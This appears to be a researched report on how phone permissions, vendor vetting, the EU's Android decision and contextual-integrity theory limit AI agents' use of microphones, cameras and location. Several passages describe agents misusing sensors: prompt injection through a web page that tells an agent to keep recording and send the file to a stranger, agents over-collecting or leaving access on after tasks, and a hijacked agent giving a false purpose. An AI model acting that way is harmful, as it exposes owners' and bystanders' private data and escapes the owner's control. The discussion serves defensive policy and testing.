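# Consent and scope limits for AI agents that can use a phone's microphone, camera and location

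## How an AI agent comes to control a phone's sensors

An AI agent combines a language model with software tools and carries out a task in several steps, without instruction at each one. On a phone, those tools can include the microphone, the camera and the location receiver, so an agent can switch on a sensor partway through a task, sometimes while the phone's owner is looking at something else. Phones have long limited what apps may sense, mostly by asking the owner for permission. Those limits date from when people operated apps themselves, and there is no agreement yet on what should limit sensing when an agent operates them.

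According to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), the built-in AI assistants of the top six Chinese phone makers had 535 million users by September 2025, 65 million more than a year earlier. This figure covers assistant use in general and does not measure how many people give the assistants multi-step tasks.

### From a question to a recording

Suppose someone hears a bird and asks an agent on their phone to identify it. The agent needs about ten seconds of sound and a rough location, since the likely species vary by region.

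The language model at the centre of the agent cannot record anything itself. It produces text, some of which is tool calls, or requests for other software to do something. Android Authority's *Why Android and iOS will never be enough for an AI-first smartphone* (2026) describes how a separate layer of software intercepts the tool call, runs the right program and returns the result to the model. To identify a bird from its song, the model might write a short plan (find the location, record the song, compare it with known songs) and then issue two tool calls, one for a coarse location and one for ten seconds of audio. Unless the recording tool caps the length, the model could just as easily obtain three hundred seconds of audio, because the length is a number it writes in the tool call.

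The program that carries out the tool call belongs to an app, and Android controls sensor access separately for each app. The owner can allow access "while using the app", "only this time" or not at all. If the app already has a standing permission, Android opens the microphone without asking again and without checking whether the recording will be used to identify a bird. Many agents rely on models that run in data centres, so the app often sends the recording to a company's server to identify the bird, and how long a copy stays there depends on the company.

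The walker agreed to only one task, but Android stored the permission for the whole app. Unless the walker chose "only this time", the permission covers every later task too, so the same agent can open the microphone next week for an errand unrelated to birds, without another prompt. The permission is wider still for Gemini, Google's assistant. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) explains that the Google app hosts Gemini on Android phones, even for people who download the separate Gemini app, so Gemini uses the Google app's microphone, camera and location permissions. The owner can refuse them, as Android Authority's *Yes, you can disable Gemini permissions on your Android phone* pointed out after a developer's complaint that nobody could went viral.

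Some direct evidence shows that an agent can keep its access after a task ends. *China's Agentic AI Controversy* (Sacks, 2026) describes a study in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute, a Chinese think tank, examined six smartphones with AI agents. The agents used accessibility services, which let software read and tap the screen and were originally built for people with disabilities. Some of the phones switched this access off after a task, but others switched it on to hail a ride with the Didi app and left it on. The sample was small and the access was to screens, not microphones, but the bird-song request would create the same kind of leftover permission.

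### The six limits of a grant

A grant of access can be limited in six ways: which sensor it covers, how long it lasts, how precise the data is, what the data is used for, who receives it and how long they keep it. An Android permission partly limits the first three and does not limit the other three.

| Limit | What the bird-song request needs | What the owner can set in an Android permission |
|---|---|---|
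| Which sensor | Microphone and location | Each sensor separately |
| How long | Ten seconds, once | While using the app, or only this time; no limit in seconds |
| How precise | Location to within a few kilometres | Precise or approximate location; no setting for sound |
| What purpose | Naming the bird | No setting |
| Who receives the data | The service that identifies the song | No setting |
| How long they keep it | Until the answer arrives | No setting |

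The walker can hardly avoid over-permissioning, which means granting more access than the task needs, because no narrower grant is available. The provider's policy then determines what happens to the data. If the walker asks through Gemini Live, the assistant's live conversation mode, the data Google collects includes recordings of the exchange. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months by default, and the user can change that to three months or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. Human reviewers read a subset of chats, which Google keeps for up to three years, along with related data such as location information, even if the user deletes the activity. Turning off the "Keep activity" setting shortens the ordinary retention period to 72 hours. Even that is a long time to keep ten seconds of birdsong, and the recording may also contain a passer-by's voice.

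### What agents in use can reach

Besides using its own permissions, Gemini can act on a phone by tapping and scrolling through other companies' apps as a person would. Singh (2026), in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, tested this feature, which reached that phone in the United States, India, Japan and the United Kingdom in November 2026. A pop-up asks the owner's permission once for each app. The owner can watch the work in a small window, stop it at any point, and must make any final payment personally. Singh ordered groceries and compared taxi fares, and used no sensor directly. But an agent that can press buttons in other apps can in principle press "record" in one that already has microphone permission, and Android would treat this as an ordinary tap in a permitted app. The feature works only with apps that Google has chosen to support, which limits where this could happen.

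ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a similar ability deeper into the phone. Its Doubao Phone Assistant appeared in December 2025 on the Nubia M153, a handset from the Chinese manufacturer ZTE. *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent* (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025) reported that the phone gave the assistant the INJECT_EVENTS permission, which manufacturers usually reserve for their own system components. This lets the assistant read the screen and simulate touches in any app, even without the developer's cooperation. Within days, users found that WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, logged them out when the assistant tried to run it, and two large banks' apps told them to disable the assistant before continuing. WeChat denied acting deliberately and suggested that its existing security controls had been triggered. ByteDance said that the assistant used the permission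 only with the user's explicit consent, made no payments, and stored no screen content in the cloud.

That last assurance is narrower than it sounds, because screen images still leave the phone. An industry expert whom Sacks cites explained that, for tasks that need planning, the phone uploads an image of the screen at each step, and the server processes it without keeping it. Defenders of the assistant attributed the alarm to commercial rivalry, since an agent that moves freely between apps takes traffic away from the apps' owners. Rivalry may explain some of the alarm, but it does not change how much the permission allows.

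The consumer version went on sale in September 2026 on a second handset, the NaviX Ultra. TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026) reported that it responds to voice activation and offers phone control as a beta feature. ByteDance also introduced a protocol, SAEP, that lets app developers refuse automation. According to 凤凰网's *豆包手机助手推出GUI合作协议 支持第三方应用自主选择* (2026), a developer may forbid all automation, or only screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. For the first 30 days, the assistant operated only system apps, ByteDance's own apps and apps whose developers had agreed. It would then gradually extend to other apps, except those whose developers had refused.

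Critics objected that a developer's silence now counts as permission. A commentary on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, *豆包手机，给大家留了30天冷静期* (2026), compared the arrangement to a neighbour who walks in because the door was not locked. It also noted that the assistant still holds the INJECT_EVENTS permission, so its restraint is voluntary. By mid-October developers had refused on behalf of 151 apps, 65 of them tied to WeChat's owner Tencent, according to Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao*. The 虎嗅网 commentary contrasted ByteDance with Google and other companies whose agents use interfaces that apps provide, but that contrast is less clear now that Gemini can also control the screen. Gemini still differs from SAEP in seeking permission from the phone's owner, through a pop-up, rather than from the app's developer.

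OpenClaw exposes sensors most openly. It is a general-purpose agent that people run on their own computer, and its companion app turns a phone into a "node", a peripheral that takes commands from a central program called the gateway. OpenClaw's *Node command policy* lists three checks that a command must pass: the phone must declare the command, the phone's approved list must include it, and the gateway's own list must include it too. The gateway's list includes location requests and push-to-talk audio by default. Whoever runs the gateway must add photos, video clips and screen recordings in a "one-time persistent opt-in", after which every task can use them.

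The phone applies its own limits in addition to the gateway's, and the two sets are independent. For text messages, OpenClaw's *Node device commands* explains that granting the phone permission does not change the gateway's policy. Location is off until the owner enables it, according to OpenClaw's *Location command*. The owner can then allow it only while the app is in use or, in Android versions from outside Google's app store, always. A separate switch makes the location approximate. On Android, the app then places it on a two-kilometre grid with slowly changing random offsets, which is precise enough for identifying a bird. The camera works only while the app is on screen, and a clip can last no more than 60 seconds, according to OpenClaw's *Camera capture*. The app's camera setting is off by default on new Android installations and on by default on iPhones, but both also require the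 operating system's permission. Clips include sound unless the request excludes it, so an agent could get its ten seconds of song by filming, but it would also collect pictures that aren't needed for the task.

These controls cover the sensor, the duration and the precision better than most. They address purpose only for location, by advising the agent to "only call when the user enabled location and understands the scope". OpenClaw (2026) states in its mobile privacy notice that the apps connect to a gateway the user chooses and that no central cloud receives everything by default. But if that gateway uses a commercial model, the model's provider receives whatever the gateway sends it.

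### Three ways to commandeer a sensor

An agent commandeers a sensor when it switches the sensor on without a deliberate act by the user at that moment, whether or not the user gave permission earlier. The recording that the walker asked for does not meet this definition, but if the agent opened the microphone again an hour later to check for more birds, that would, even though the app's permission had not changed.

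An agent's provider can deliberately give it control of a phone's sensors through default settings and updates. The Nanfang researchers found assistants that turned on accessibility access without notifying the user. In a milder case, OpenClaw's developers added a camera switch on Android and set it to "on" for everyone who already had the app. They did this so that an update would not break a working camera, which was a sensible reason, but the phones' owners did not make the choice.

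An outsider can gain control of a phone's sensors by misleading the agent. One method is prompt injection, which is text in a message or web page that an agent wrongly obeys as an instruction. For example, a web page about local birds might contain a line telling the agent to keep recording and send the file to a stranger. The operating system would allow the recording because the app would be genuine and its permission valid.

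An agent can also misuse a phone's sensors through its own misjudgement, even when nobody intends harm. It might record for five minutes as a precaution, or turn on the camera because a picture would help. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes such as "sharing your data with third parties unexpectedly", and tells users to supervise its tasks closely. A simpler error occurs before any planning starts, when a noise that sounds like "Hey Google" wakes the assistant. If Gemini responds, it treats what follows as a normal request.

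The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A law that binds providers does little to stop a malicious web page, and filtering out malicious text doesn't change a provider's defaults. A hard cap on recording time would apply in all three cases, but it would limit only how long the agent can record.

### Two older models of sensing by phone

Researchers met part of this problem well before language models. In participatory sensing, volunteers collect data such as noise levels with their own phones. *Mobile Crowd Sensing and Computing* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2015) traces the idea to Burke and colleagues. *Trust and Privacy in Mobile Experience Sharing* (Krontiris, Langheinrich and Shilton) contrasts it with opportunistic sensing. Participants in participatory sensing decide on the spot when to report data, while in opportunistic sensing the phone takes a sample without its owner's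 knowledge whenever its state, such as its location, matches the requirements of a sensing task. Guo and colleagues treat the two as ends of a range of human involvement.

An agent that samples sensors by itself is near the opportunistic end, because recording starts when circumstances match the task rather than when the owner decides to record. However, Guo and colleagues regard even opportunistic sensing as explicit to its participants, since they joined an application whose whole purpose is to collect data. Someone who asks an agent to run an errand has not joined a sensing project, and the model may determine what to sense only after the errand has begun. There is also a risk after collection. Krontiris and colleagues observed that most of the older systems stored their data on central servers, and that the data was sometimes used for purposes other than the one for which people had collected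 it.

### Five views on who should set the limits

Some people favour permission prompts, which let the phone's owner allow or refuse each kind of access. Others would rely on the maker of the operating system to vet agents and control their access to the sensors. A third group wants software to judge each request by its context, so that an agent might be allowed to use the microphone for a question about birdsong but not for a restaurant booking. Engineers who distrust both human attention and software judgement prefer fixed technical limits, such as a cap on recording time or an approximate location, that apply regardless of what anyone has agreed to. A fifth view would give the people being sensed, including those who do not own the phone, a say in what data agents collect and what happens to it.

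## The owner decides through permission prompts

People want different things from an assistant on their phone. A blind person might want one that watches through the camera all day and describes what is ahead. A lawyer might want no assistant near the microphone during client meetings. The walker who asked about the bird might share ten seconds of sound from a wood but not from the kitchen at home. Any single rule will be wrong for some of them, so supporters of permission prompts want the phone's owner to decide. The owner knows what a task is worth and can usually see what else the phone might pick up.

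Prompts also let the owner refuse. An owner can deny an agent the microphone, still let it use location, and change either answer later. According to Apple's *App privacy access settings*, even on phones that an employer manages, the employer's management software can turn off an app's access to the camera or microphone, but only the user can turn it on.

The argument also applies to competition between assistants. Google makes both Android and Gemini. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* describes voice activation, acting in other apps and reading the user's context as "almost exclusively available to Gemini" on Android phones. If Google alone decides who gets these features, it also decides which rivals can compete. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that regulation must secure equal access for rivals, and notes that ordinary antitrust cases can take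 a decade to produce a remedy.

The digital-rights group EFF points to an older idea, that software should be its user's agent. The old technical name for a web browser is "user agent", because it fetches and displays information for a person. EFF was criticising an experimental Google check that would let companies block people who run versions of Android without Google's software. Many of those people chose them to avoid trackers and advertisements, so a company that decides which software is trustworthy can shut out the people who care most about privacy.

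All this supports a free choice of assistants more than it supports using prompts to limit sensing. An owner could choose among ten assistants and still be unable to make any of them stop recording after ten seconds. The Commission connects the choice of assistant to control over sensing by noting that users can pick an assistant with better privacy. But to do that, owners need to know how the assistants differ, and the prompt is often the only description they see.

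### How permissions work on Android and iPhones

Android grants some permissions when the owner installs an app and others while the app runs. The install-time permissions cover what Google considers low-risk, including internet access, and the owner sees no prompt for them. Until 2015, apps also requested the microphone, camera and location at installation, in a single list that the owner had to accept in full to use the app. Android 6 replaced this with runtime permissions, which let the owner allow or deny each kind of access when an app first asks for it. Because internet access is still granted at installation, an agent that has permission to record needs no further permission to send the recording to a server.

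Google's *Change app permissions on your Android phone* lists the settings that an owner may find for location, the camera and the microphone:

| Setting | When the app has access |
|---|---|
| All the time (location only) | At any moment, even when the owner is not using the app |
| Only while using the app | While the owner is using it |
| Ask every time | After a new prompt each time the owner opens the app, until they have finished with it |
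| Don't allow | Never |

The "Ask every time" setting is the lasting form of the prompt's "only this time" button. It is the narrowest permission available, but it covers a session with the app rather than a single recording. If the walker lets the agent use the microphone to record the bird and then asks it to plan dinner in the same session, the agent could record again without a new prompt.

"While using the app" also allows more than its name suggests. Android counts an app as in use when it is on the screen or running certain tasks that show a continuing notification. A navigation app needs this to give directions after the driver has switched to another app. An agent could use it to keep recording when it is no longer on the walker's screen. Only the notification and Android's small microphone indicator would show that it was still recording.

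When an iPhone app first tries to use the microphone or camera, the owner sees a permission request with an explanation written by the app's developer. After that, the microphone setting is either on or off for each app. The owner can allow location access once, while using the app, or always. Both iPhones and Android phones also let the owner give an app an approximate location instead of a precise one.

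Computers can require more permissions. Apple has separate Mac settings for controlling other apps, monitoring the keyboard and mouse, and recording the screen and system audio, so an agent that operates a Mac the way a person does may need several of these permissions.

Owners can withdraw any of these permissions. Android's permission manager shows which apps hold each one, and two switches cut off the camera or the microphone for every app. On an iPhone, resetting "Location & Privacy" clears every app's permissions, so each must ask again. Android can also remove permissions from apps that the owner has stopped using, but this does little to limit an agent that the owner uses every day. Revoking a permission stops future recordings but doesn't delete copies already on a server.

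### The European Commission's decision on Android

The European Union is about to make these prompts much more important. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) regulates very large platforms ("gatekeepers"). Its Article 6(7) requires Google to give other companies free and effective access to the Android features that Google's own services use. On 27 January 2026, the European Commission opened proceedings on how Google should do this for AI services. It published draft measures on 27 April and adopted a binding decision on 16 July. The decision applies to all Android devices, whatever the manufacturer, and about 60% of mobile users in Europe have one.

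The decision covers 11 features, which the European Commission sorts into four groups:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Starting an assistant | Long press on the home button; always-on wake words |
| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone; context-aware intelligence; ambient data |
| Actions | Integration with other apps; automated control of apps through a virtual screen; control of system settings |
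| Computing resources | Android's built-in AI models; models that other developers install; running in the background |

Three of the features directly involve sensors. An always-on wake word will let owners call a rival assistant by voice, as "Hey Google" calls Gemini, even when the screen is off or the phone is on standby, so the phone has to listen continuously. Apple (2026), in its response to the Commission's consultation, quotes a paragraph from the April draft that would let the assistant go on recording after the wake word "until the user decides to finish its request or conversation". Apple objected that the operating system would no longer decide when recording stops.

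Context-aware intelligence lets an assistant stay active and offer suggestions before the user asks. It can use screen contents and sensor data such as location. The Commission's examples include showing a flight booking number during a phone call and suggesting a restaurant while the user chats with a friend. The April draft listed a broader set of inputs, including device audio, notifications, contacts and text messages.

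The Commission uses "ambient data" to mean the continuous stream from a device's microphone, camera, screen and speakers. It lists sound detection as one use, and this could easily include birdsong. An assistant with this access could name each bird for someone on a walk without being asked, but each time it switched on the microphone to do so, it would be commandeering it.

Rival assistants will get ambient data "under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as apply to Google". This standard ties rivals to Google's own practice without specifying how often a prompt must appear or what it must contain. A rival can therefore rely on one broad permission if that is enough for Gemini. Google can't require stricter prompts for rivals without also accepting them for Gemini, which gives it a commercial reason to keep prompts light.

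The European Commission also states that Google must not make access depend on "unnecessarily cumbersome settings" or additional friction, or reserve it for the phone's default assistant. The concern about friction is reasonable, since a company could drive people away from a competitor by surrounding it with warnings. The Commission's April *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android* already contained the principle and applied it to both preinstalled apps and apps that users install themselves.

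As Apple quotes it, paragraph 141 of the draft allowed developers to describe their use of data "in their own language" and obtain consent "from inside the application". It also required Google to avoid adding friction through "unnecessary recurring prompts". The Commission revised the measures before July, so the wording that now binds Google may differ, but the Commission's summary of the final decision keeps the general ban on adding friction.

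That bar on recurring prompts makes it harder to give owners control over each task. An owner can agree to recording the bird and refuse the next recording only if a prompt appears every time the agent opens the microphone, and that is a recurring prompt. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some repetition. Google could probably also repeat a prompt if it did so for every assistant, including Gemini, since the friction would then not fall only on its rivals.

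Consent matters most for wake words and ambient data. Google may reserve five of the other features, including context-aware intelligence, for assistants that pass a certification process. An assistant may therefore need a certificate to change the screen brightness, but Google can't require one for wake words or ambient data. European data protection law still applies to these two features, and Google may take strictly necessary measures to protect the integrity of Android. Otherwise, under the decision, continuous access to a microphone or camera depends mainly on the user's agreement.

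Google must build the features into Android 18 by 1 August 2027. It must let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time by 1 August 2028, with Android 19. The draft measures set deadlines in early 2027, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal commentary that compares the draft with the final version. The commentary counts 12 features in the final measures, while the Commission counts 11. If Google later adds a function to one of these features for its own assistant, it must give rivals the function at the same time.

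The timetable now also depends on a court case. According to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert, Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court on 28 September 2026 to annul the decision in full or in part. Such a case does not by itself suspend a decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise. Google objects in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that outside apps would get powerful permissions without the vetting that phone makers now provide. In the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), executive vice-president Teresa Ribera defended the decision as a way to give people a choice of assistants while protecting their privacy.

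### What a prompt could tell the walker

A permission prompt that covers only identifying a bird could read: "Allow the agent to make one ten-second recording and use your approximate location to identify a bird? The identification service will receive the recording and delete it after answering." Neither Android nor iOS shows such a prompt today. Most of it would be easy to write, but the phone could enforce only some of its terms.

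The phone can already limit an agent to the sensors the owner chooses and to an approximate location, but no permission setting keeps a nearby conversation out of the recording.

The ten-second limit would depend on the app following it. An operating system could enforce a time limit by closing the microphone when the time ran out.

The purpose of access is harder to state in a prompt. A developer whose app only identifies birds can write "to identify birds" in the iPhone prompt and be right nearly every time. The developer of a general agent has to write the explanation before knowing what users will ask for, so it will only say something vague about hearing the user and their surroundings. The agent's language model could instead write a specific explanation for each task, but then the owner would be relying on the agent's own account of what it was doing. A model that had obeyed a prompt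 injection could still write "to name a bird", and the operating system could not detect that the explanation was false.

A permission prompt may appear before an agent has decided who will receive a recording. The agent may choose an identification service only after it has made the recording, or may first send the sound to the company that runs its language model. A prompt could name the first recipient if the agent had already chosen it, but could not guarantee where the recording went next. Google's User Data policy requires Android developers to disclose what data they collect, how they use it and who they share it with, but those disclosures describe the app as a whole. Apple users can partly check afterwards where their data went by generating a report of the requests that their device sent to Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers for AI tasks, over the last 15 minutes or seven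 days. The report does not show what a rival's agent sent to another company.

The phone can't control whether a company deletes the copy on its server, so the prompt could only repeat the company's promise. For Gemini Live, the promise in the imagined prompt would be false, since Google's shortest retention setting is 72 hours.

A prompt this specific would also have to appear for almost every task, since the length, purpose and recipients change from one to the next. For a single bird that is a small burden, although the bird may be gone before the walker finishes reading. Someone who gives an agent twenty errands a day could face dozens of prompts. Apple cites a survey in which most people granted agents more access than their tasks needed. When an agent acts on its own initiative, its owner may not be looking at the phone. The agent must then either wait for an answer and miss the bird,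 or rely on a permission the owner gave weeks earlier for something else.

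## The operating system's maker vets and mediates

If owners cannot answer a prompt for every recording, someone else has to do part of the checking. When they opposed the European Commission's measures for Android in 2026, Apple and Google both argued that the operating system's maker should do it.

Apple's 13 May submission responded to the 27 April draft, so some of its complaints concern terms the Commission later changed. The measures do not bind Apple, but the same article of the Digital Markets Act covers iPhones, and Apple wrote that it would not accept such risks for its own system.

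### Apple's case against relying on consent

Apple argues that a consent screen doesn't protect people from an app built to eavesdrop, and only makes the person who agreed responsible for the result. Apple says consent works when people can see the consequences, as when they sign up for a newsletter.

Continuous, combined access is much harder to judge. An owner might let an assistant hear the room one day, read the screen the next and operate other apps a week later. Each choice could be reasonable, but together they would let the assistant overhear a password and then use it. Under the draft, several apps could hold such permissions at once. Apple expected that a screen explaining all this would be too long for anyone to take in, and that the Commission would reject it as friction.

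A hijacked assistant could also harm people other than its owner, for example by impersonating the owner to defraud the owner's contacts. Apple compares relying on individual consent here to letting a driver decide whether a car should have brakes.

Apple's technical argument is that an app can restrain itself but not other apps. The operating system controls which functions each app may call and keeps apps in separate compartments, which is called sandboxing. Apple therefore calls it "the only layer capable of enforcing system-wide safeguards and purpose limitation". This is largely right about enforcement, since an operating system can block an app from using the microphone however the app is written. But it does not settle who should write the rules, because the same software could enforce limits set by a regulator, an independent laboratory or the phone's owner.

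Apple trusts the maker with the rules because people hold the maker responsible when something goes wrong, while app developers may profit from collecting data. Apple's own examples give mixed support to vetting. The Android app iRecorder recorded sound every 15 minutes and sent it to a remote server. Apple takes this case from a report by the security company Kaspersky on malware in Google Play, the app store that Google polices. The banking malware SharkBot, another of Apple's examples, also spread through Google Play. These cases are better evidence for limits that keep working after installation than for checks before it.

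### The bird-song request through a trusted agent

Apple proposes a trusted agent inside the operating system. A rival assistant would ask this agent for what it needed instead of opening the microphone itself. The agent would carry out the sensitive part of the task and return only what the request required. Apple wants the agent to narrow requests, filter out especially sensitive material, check proposed actions and ask the owner for confirmation where appropriate.

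Apple's list of functions suggests how a case like the bird song would go, though Apple does not work through one. The walker asks a rival assistant what is singing. The assistant asks the system's agent for ten seconds of sound and a rough location. The system's agent confirms that the walker has just made such a request, opens the microphone for ten seconds and rounds the location to a few kilometres. The assistant receives the clip and the rounded location, has the song identified and answers.

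Since the assistant never controls the microphone, it keeps no permission that it could use next week. If it requests more sound an hour later, the system's agent finds no matching request from the walker and can refuse. If a malicious web page has caused the assistant to request five minutes of sound, the system's agent can compare the request with the task and shorten the recording.

This would fit the sensor, the duration and the precision to the task, and it would give the purpose some effect, which no Android permission does. But the assistant's provider could still keep the clip or send it on. A stricter version could identify the bird on the phone and hand over only the species name, but then the rival would be reading out the operating system's answer and would have little left to compete on.

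Apple criticises AI agents as unpredictable and asks for deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that gives the same answer every time. Yet it describes the proposal's trusted agent as "AI-native" and expects it to interpret natural language. Apple also states that no language model is immune to prompt injection. If the trusted agent uses a language model to decide whether a request is reasonable, a well-written false explanation could get an unreasonable request approved. A fixed cap on recording time would still apply, so how well users are protected depends heavily on which checks Apple would leave to ordinary code.

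On 8 June, Apple introduced Siri AI, a new version of its assistant, and announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it that year. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the company had offered to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the proposed intermediary, which it calls the Trusted System Agent, over 18 months, and the Commission refused. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) reports the Commission's position that Apple asked for a blanket exemption, which the law does not offer. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because Apple's plan would have given Siri AI full access from the first day while rivals waited up to 18 months for theirs.

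Apple still planned to offer Siri AI on Macs in the EU. *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* points out that Macs are relatively unrestricted and may already run dozens of outside AI apps, which makes the safety argument ring "a little hollow". The gatekeeper rules do not cover macOS (Lefebvre, 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*), so the law seems to explain the difference better than the risk does. According to Aymeric (2026, *Siri AI*), Bloomberg was reporting by October that European iPhones would not get Siri AI before 2027 and that Apple had knowingly used the feature's absence to put pressure on Brussels.

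### Google's objections to the final decision

Google first objected to losing the vetting that phone makers do. On 5 August, two of its Android security executives, Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), published a fuller statement, *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*. They welcomed some progress since the draft, including a qualification process for certain features, but argued that the process had large gaps.

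Their main complaint is that ambient data is outside it. Google must open this data to any app, and they warn that "continuous, hidden background access" is what malware authors want. The access may not be hidden, because the decision gives it to rivals under the same user-awareness conditions as Google. If Android shows an indicator when Gemini listens, it can show one for a rival. But they are right that nobody has to vet the app before it gets access.

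They also object to the requirement that owners be able to bypass the qualification process and let an unqualified app operate the screen, because scammers could talk people into doing so. The bypass would presumably also let people run assistants they wrote themselves, so removing it would hurt legitimate users too.

Twelve outside experts signed the statement, several of whom work for firms that test or certify products. They endorsed Google's call for deeper consultation with security specialists, which is narrower than its full list of objections.

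### Certification for five features

The final decision lets Google restrict five features to assistants that meet privacy, security and integrity standards:

| Restricted feature | What an assistant could do with it |
|---|---|
| Screen automation | Order groceries by operating a shop's app in a separate virtual window |
| Structured on-device integration | Send a message or create a note through functions that other apps offer |
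| System integration | Turn on "do not disturb" or turn off Bluetooth |
| Central access to app data | Search data that apps have stored on the phone and agreed to share |
| Context-aware intelligence | Suggest something unprompted, using the screen or the phone's location |

Google's conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and it may not add commercial ones. The European Commission says that independent third parties will certify assistants alongside Google. Google must publish draft terms for consultation by 1 February 2027. By 1 May, it must publish final terms and start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks, so a company that applied on the first day could have its answer about two months before the August deadline for the features.

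Kleidermacher and Liderman complain that an app could qualify through an outside certifier "without any oversight by Google or device manufacturers". They want Google to keep the power to approve, suspend and revoke. But according to Wolters Kluwer, Google already approves the certifiers, can revoke any certificate and appoints the body that hears appeals. It can also temporarily suspend an assistant if it has "a consistent body of evidence" of serious and immediate harm. Google appears to lack the final say on each app that an outside certifier passes.

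Leaving ambient data off the list weakens the restriction on context-aware intelligence. A developer who failed certification could still ask the owner for the microphone stream, send it to a server and infer much of the walker's situation from it. The Commission may have left ambient data off because any Android app can already request the microphone through an ordinary runtime permission. But continuous listening exposes far more than a single recording, which would be a reason to check it more carefully.

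### Vetting by a competitor

Google would approve the certifiers that judge rivals to its own assistant, Gemini, and Apple would run the agent that rivals to its Siri had to go through. Scott Morton (2026), in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe*, compares how Google reserves Android features for Gemini with its conduct in search. A US court found in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying for default placement on other companies' devices. A company with this control over its rivals has a commercial reason to judge them strictly, even if the risks it names are real.

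Google's and Apple's own assistants keep their access. The April draft required any vetting to apply "equally to all developers", including Google's parent Alphabet. Apple called this a false equivalence, because the platform's maker is responsible for the whole system and continuously audits its own components, while an outside developer may be unknown. That argument is fair for malicious developers but much weaker for prompt injection, since a web page that misleads a rival assistant might mislead Siri or Gemini too. The Commission's explanation of the final decision describes the eligibility conditions as limits on third parties and does not state that Gemini must meet them.

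Scott Morton goes further and says Apple's privacy argument fails because users are asking for assistants that read their email, Apple has already let Google's AI into iOS by building Siri on Gemini models, and platforms can set standards for other companies that want access. The Gemini point proves less than she suggests. She reports that Apple says it will use the model's parameters and then discard the personal data, which is different from letting Google's own app listen. Her point about standards is stronger, and it means she accepts vetting in principle. In *A big win for Android interoperability*, the Open Home Foundation is less worried about the risks and judges that the decision's benefits far outweigh them.

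The Commission was stricter about this conflict of interest in March 2025, when it ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' connected devices. It held that a gatekeeper cannot choose who benefits, and that Apple could not justify restrictions merely because outsiders were not Apple, since trust was "a subjective assessment". Wolters Kluwer's commentary says the new certification scheme is hard to reconcile with that position, and suggests the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than connected devices.

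### What a certificate would have to measure

Under the decision, an assistant may have to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", and its developer may have to stay "abreast of emerging AI-based vulnerabilities". The commentary's objection is that the Commission cannot test these conditions the way it could test a permission's scope. One reviewer might pass an assistant that another would fail, and Google could defend either result.

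In April, EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026) proposed making deep system access depend on certification under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Google would then no longer set the standard, but the change would not by itself provide a test for agents. Kleidermacher and Liderman note that even the European baseline standard for securing AI, released in December 2025, does not yet address the particular threats agents face.

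Some of the vague conditions could be made measurable. To test for prompt injection, a laboratory could have an assistant read a large set of pages containing planted malicious instructions and count how often it opened the microphone without a request from the user. A competition that Apple cites used a similar measure, dividing successful attacks by attempts, and all 13 leading models failed at least some of the time. Requiring zero failures would probably exclude every assistant, so the certifier would have to publish the failure rate it accepted.

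An assistant that resists attackers may still collect too much data by itself. A laboratory could test for this by giving it the bird-song request a hundred times and noting how many seconds of sound it recorded, how precise a location it requested and which servers received the data. Checking that those servers deleted the clip would require auditing the provider, which is harder to do in four weeks.

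Google would have to submit Gemini to the same tests, with published results, to answer the charge of bias. It would then find it hard to reject a rival for a failure rate lower than Gemini's. The laboratory would also need to repeat the tests whenever a provider changed the model behind its assistant. Providers can change the model on their servers without updating the app, so an assistant certified in June could behave differently by September.

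## Software decides from the context of the request

Certifiers approve an assistant as a whole before its users have asked it for anything, so certification can't determine whether the assistant should turn on the microphone in a particular situation. Asking the user for permission can, but it interrupts them each time. Some researchers therefore want software to judge each request, based on what it can find out about the request's purpose and where the data would go.

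Much of this work draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* criticises the theory but describes it as a dominant one, perhaps the dominant one, among policy-oriented scholars in law and computer science. US state privacy laws still rely mostly on giving people notice and a choice.

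### Contextual integrity

*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. A flow is any passage of information from one party to another, and it is appropriate when it fits the norms of its social setting, such as health care or education. Sharing information is therefore not a loss of privacy in itself. *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (Nissenbaum, 2011) gives the example of patients who accept that their doctor may consult a specialist but would be shocked if the doctor sold their records to a marketing company.

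A norm of this kind has five parameters: the sender, the recipient, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the terms on which the sender passes it on, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Consent is one possible term. Others are that the recipient keeps the information in confidence, that the law requires the sender to hand it over, and that each side learns the same things about the other.

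| Parameter | The bird-song recording |
|---|---|
| Sender | The walker, through the agent |
| Recipient | A service that identifies birds |
| Subject | The walker, whose location the request reveals, and anyone whose voice is in the clip |
| Type of information | Ten seconds of sound from a wood, and a rough location |
| Terms | In confidence; the recipient deletes both after use |

This flow looks appropriate. It resembles asking a knowledgeable friend about a song, and few people would expect the friend to keep a record of where the person asking had been.

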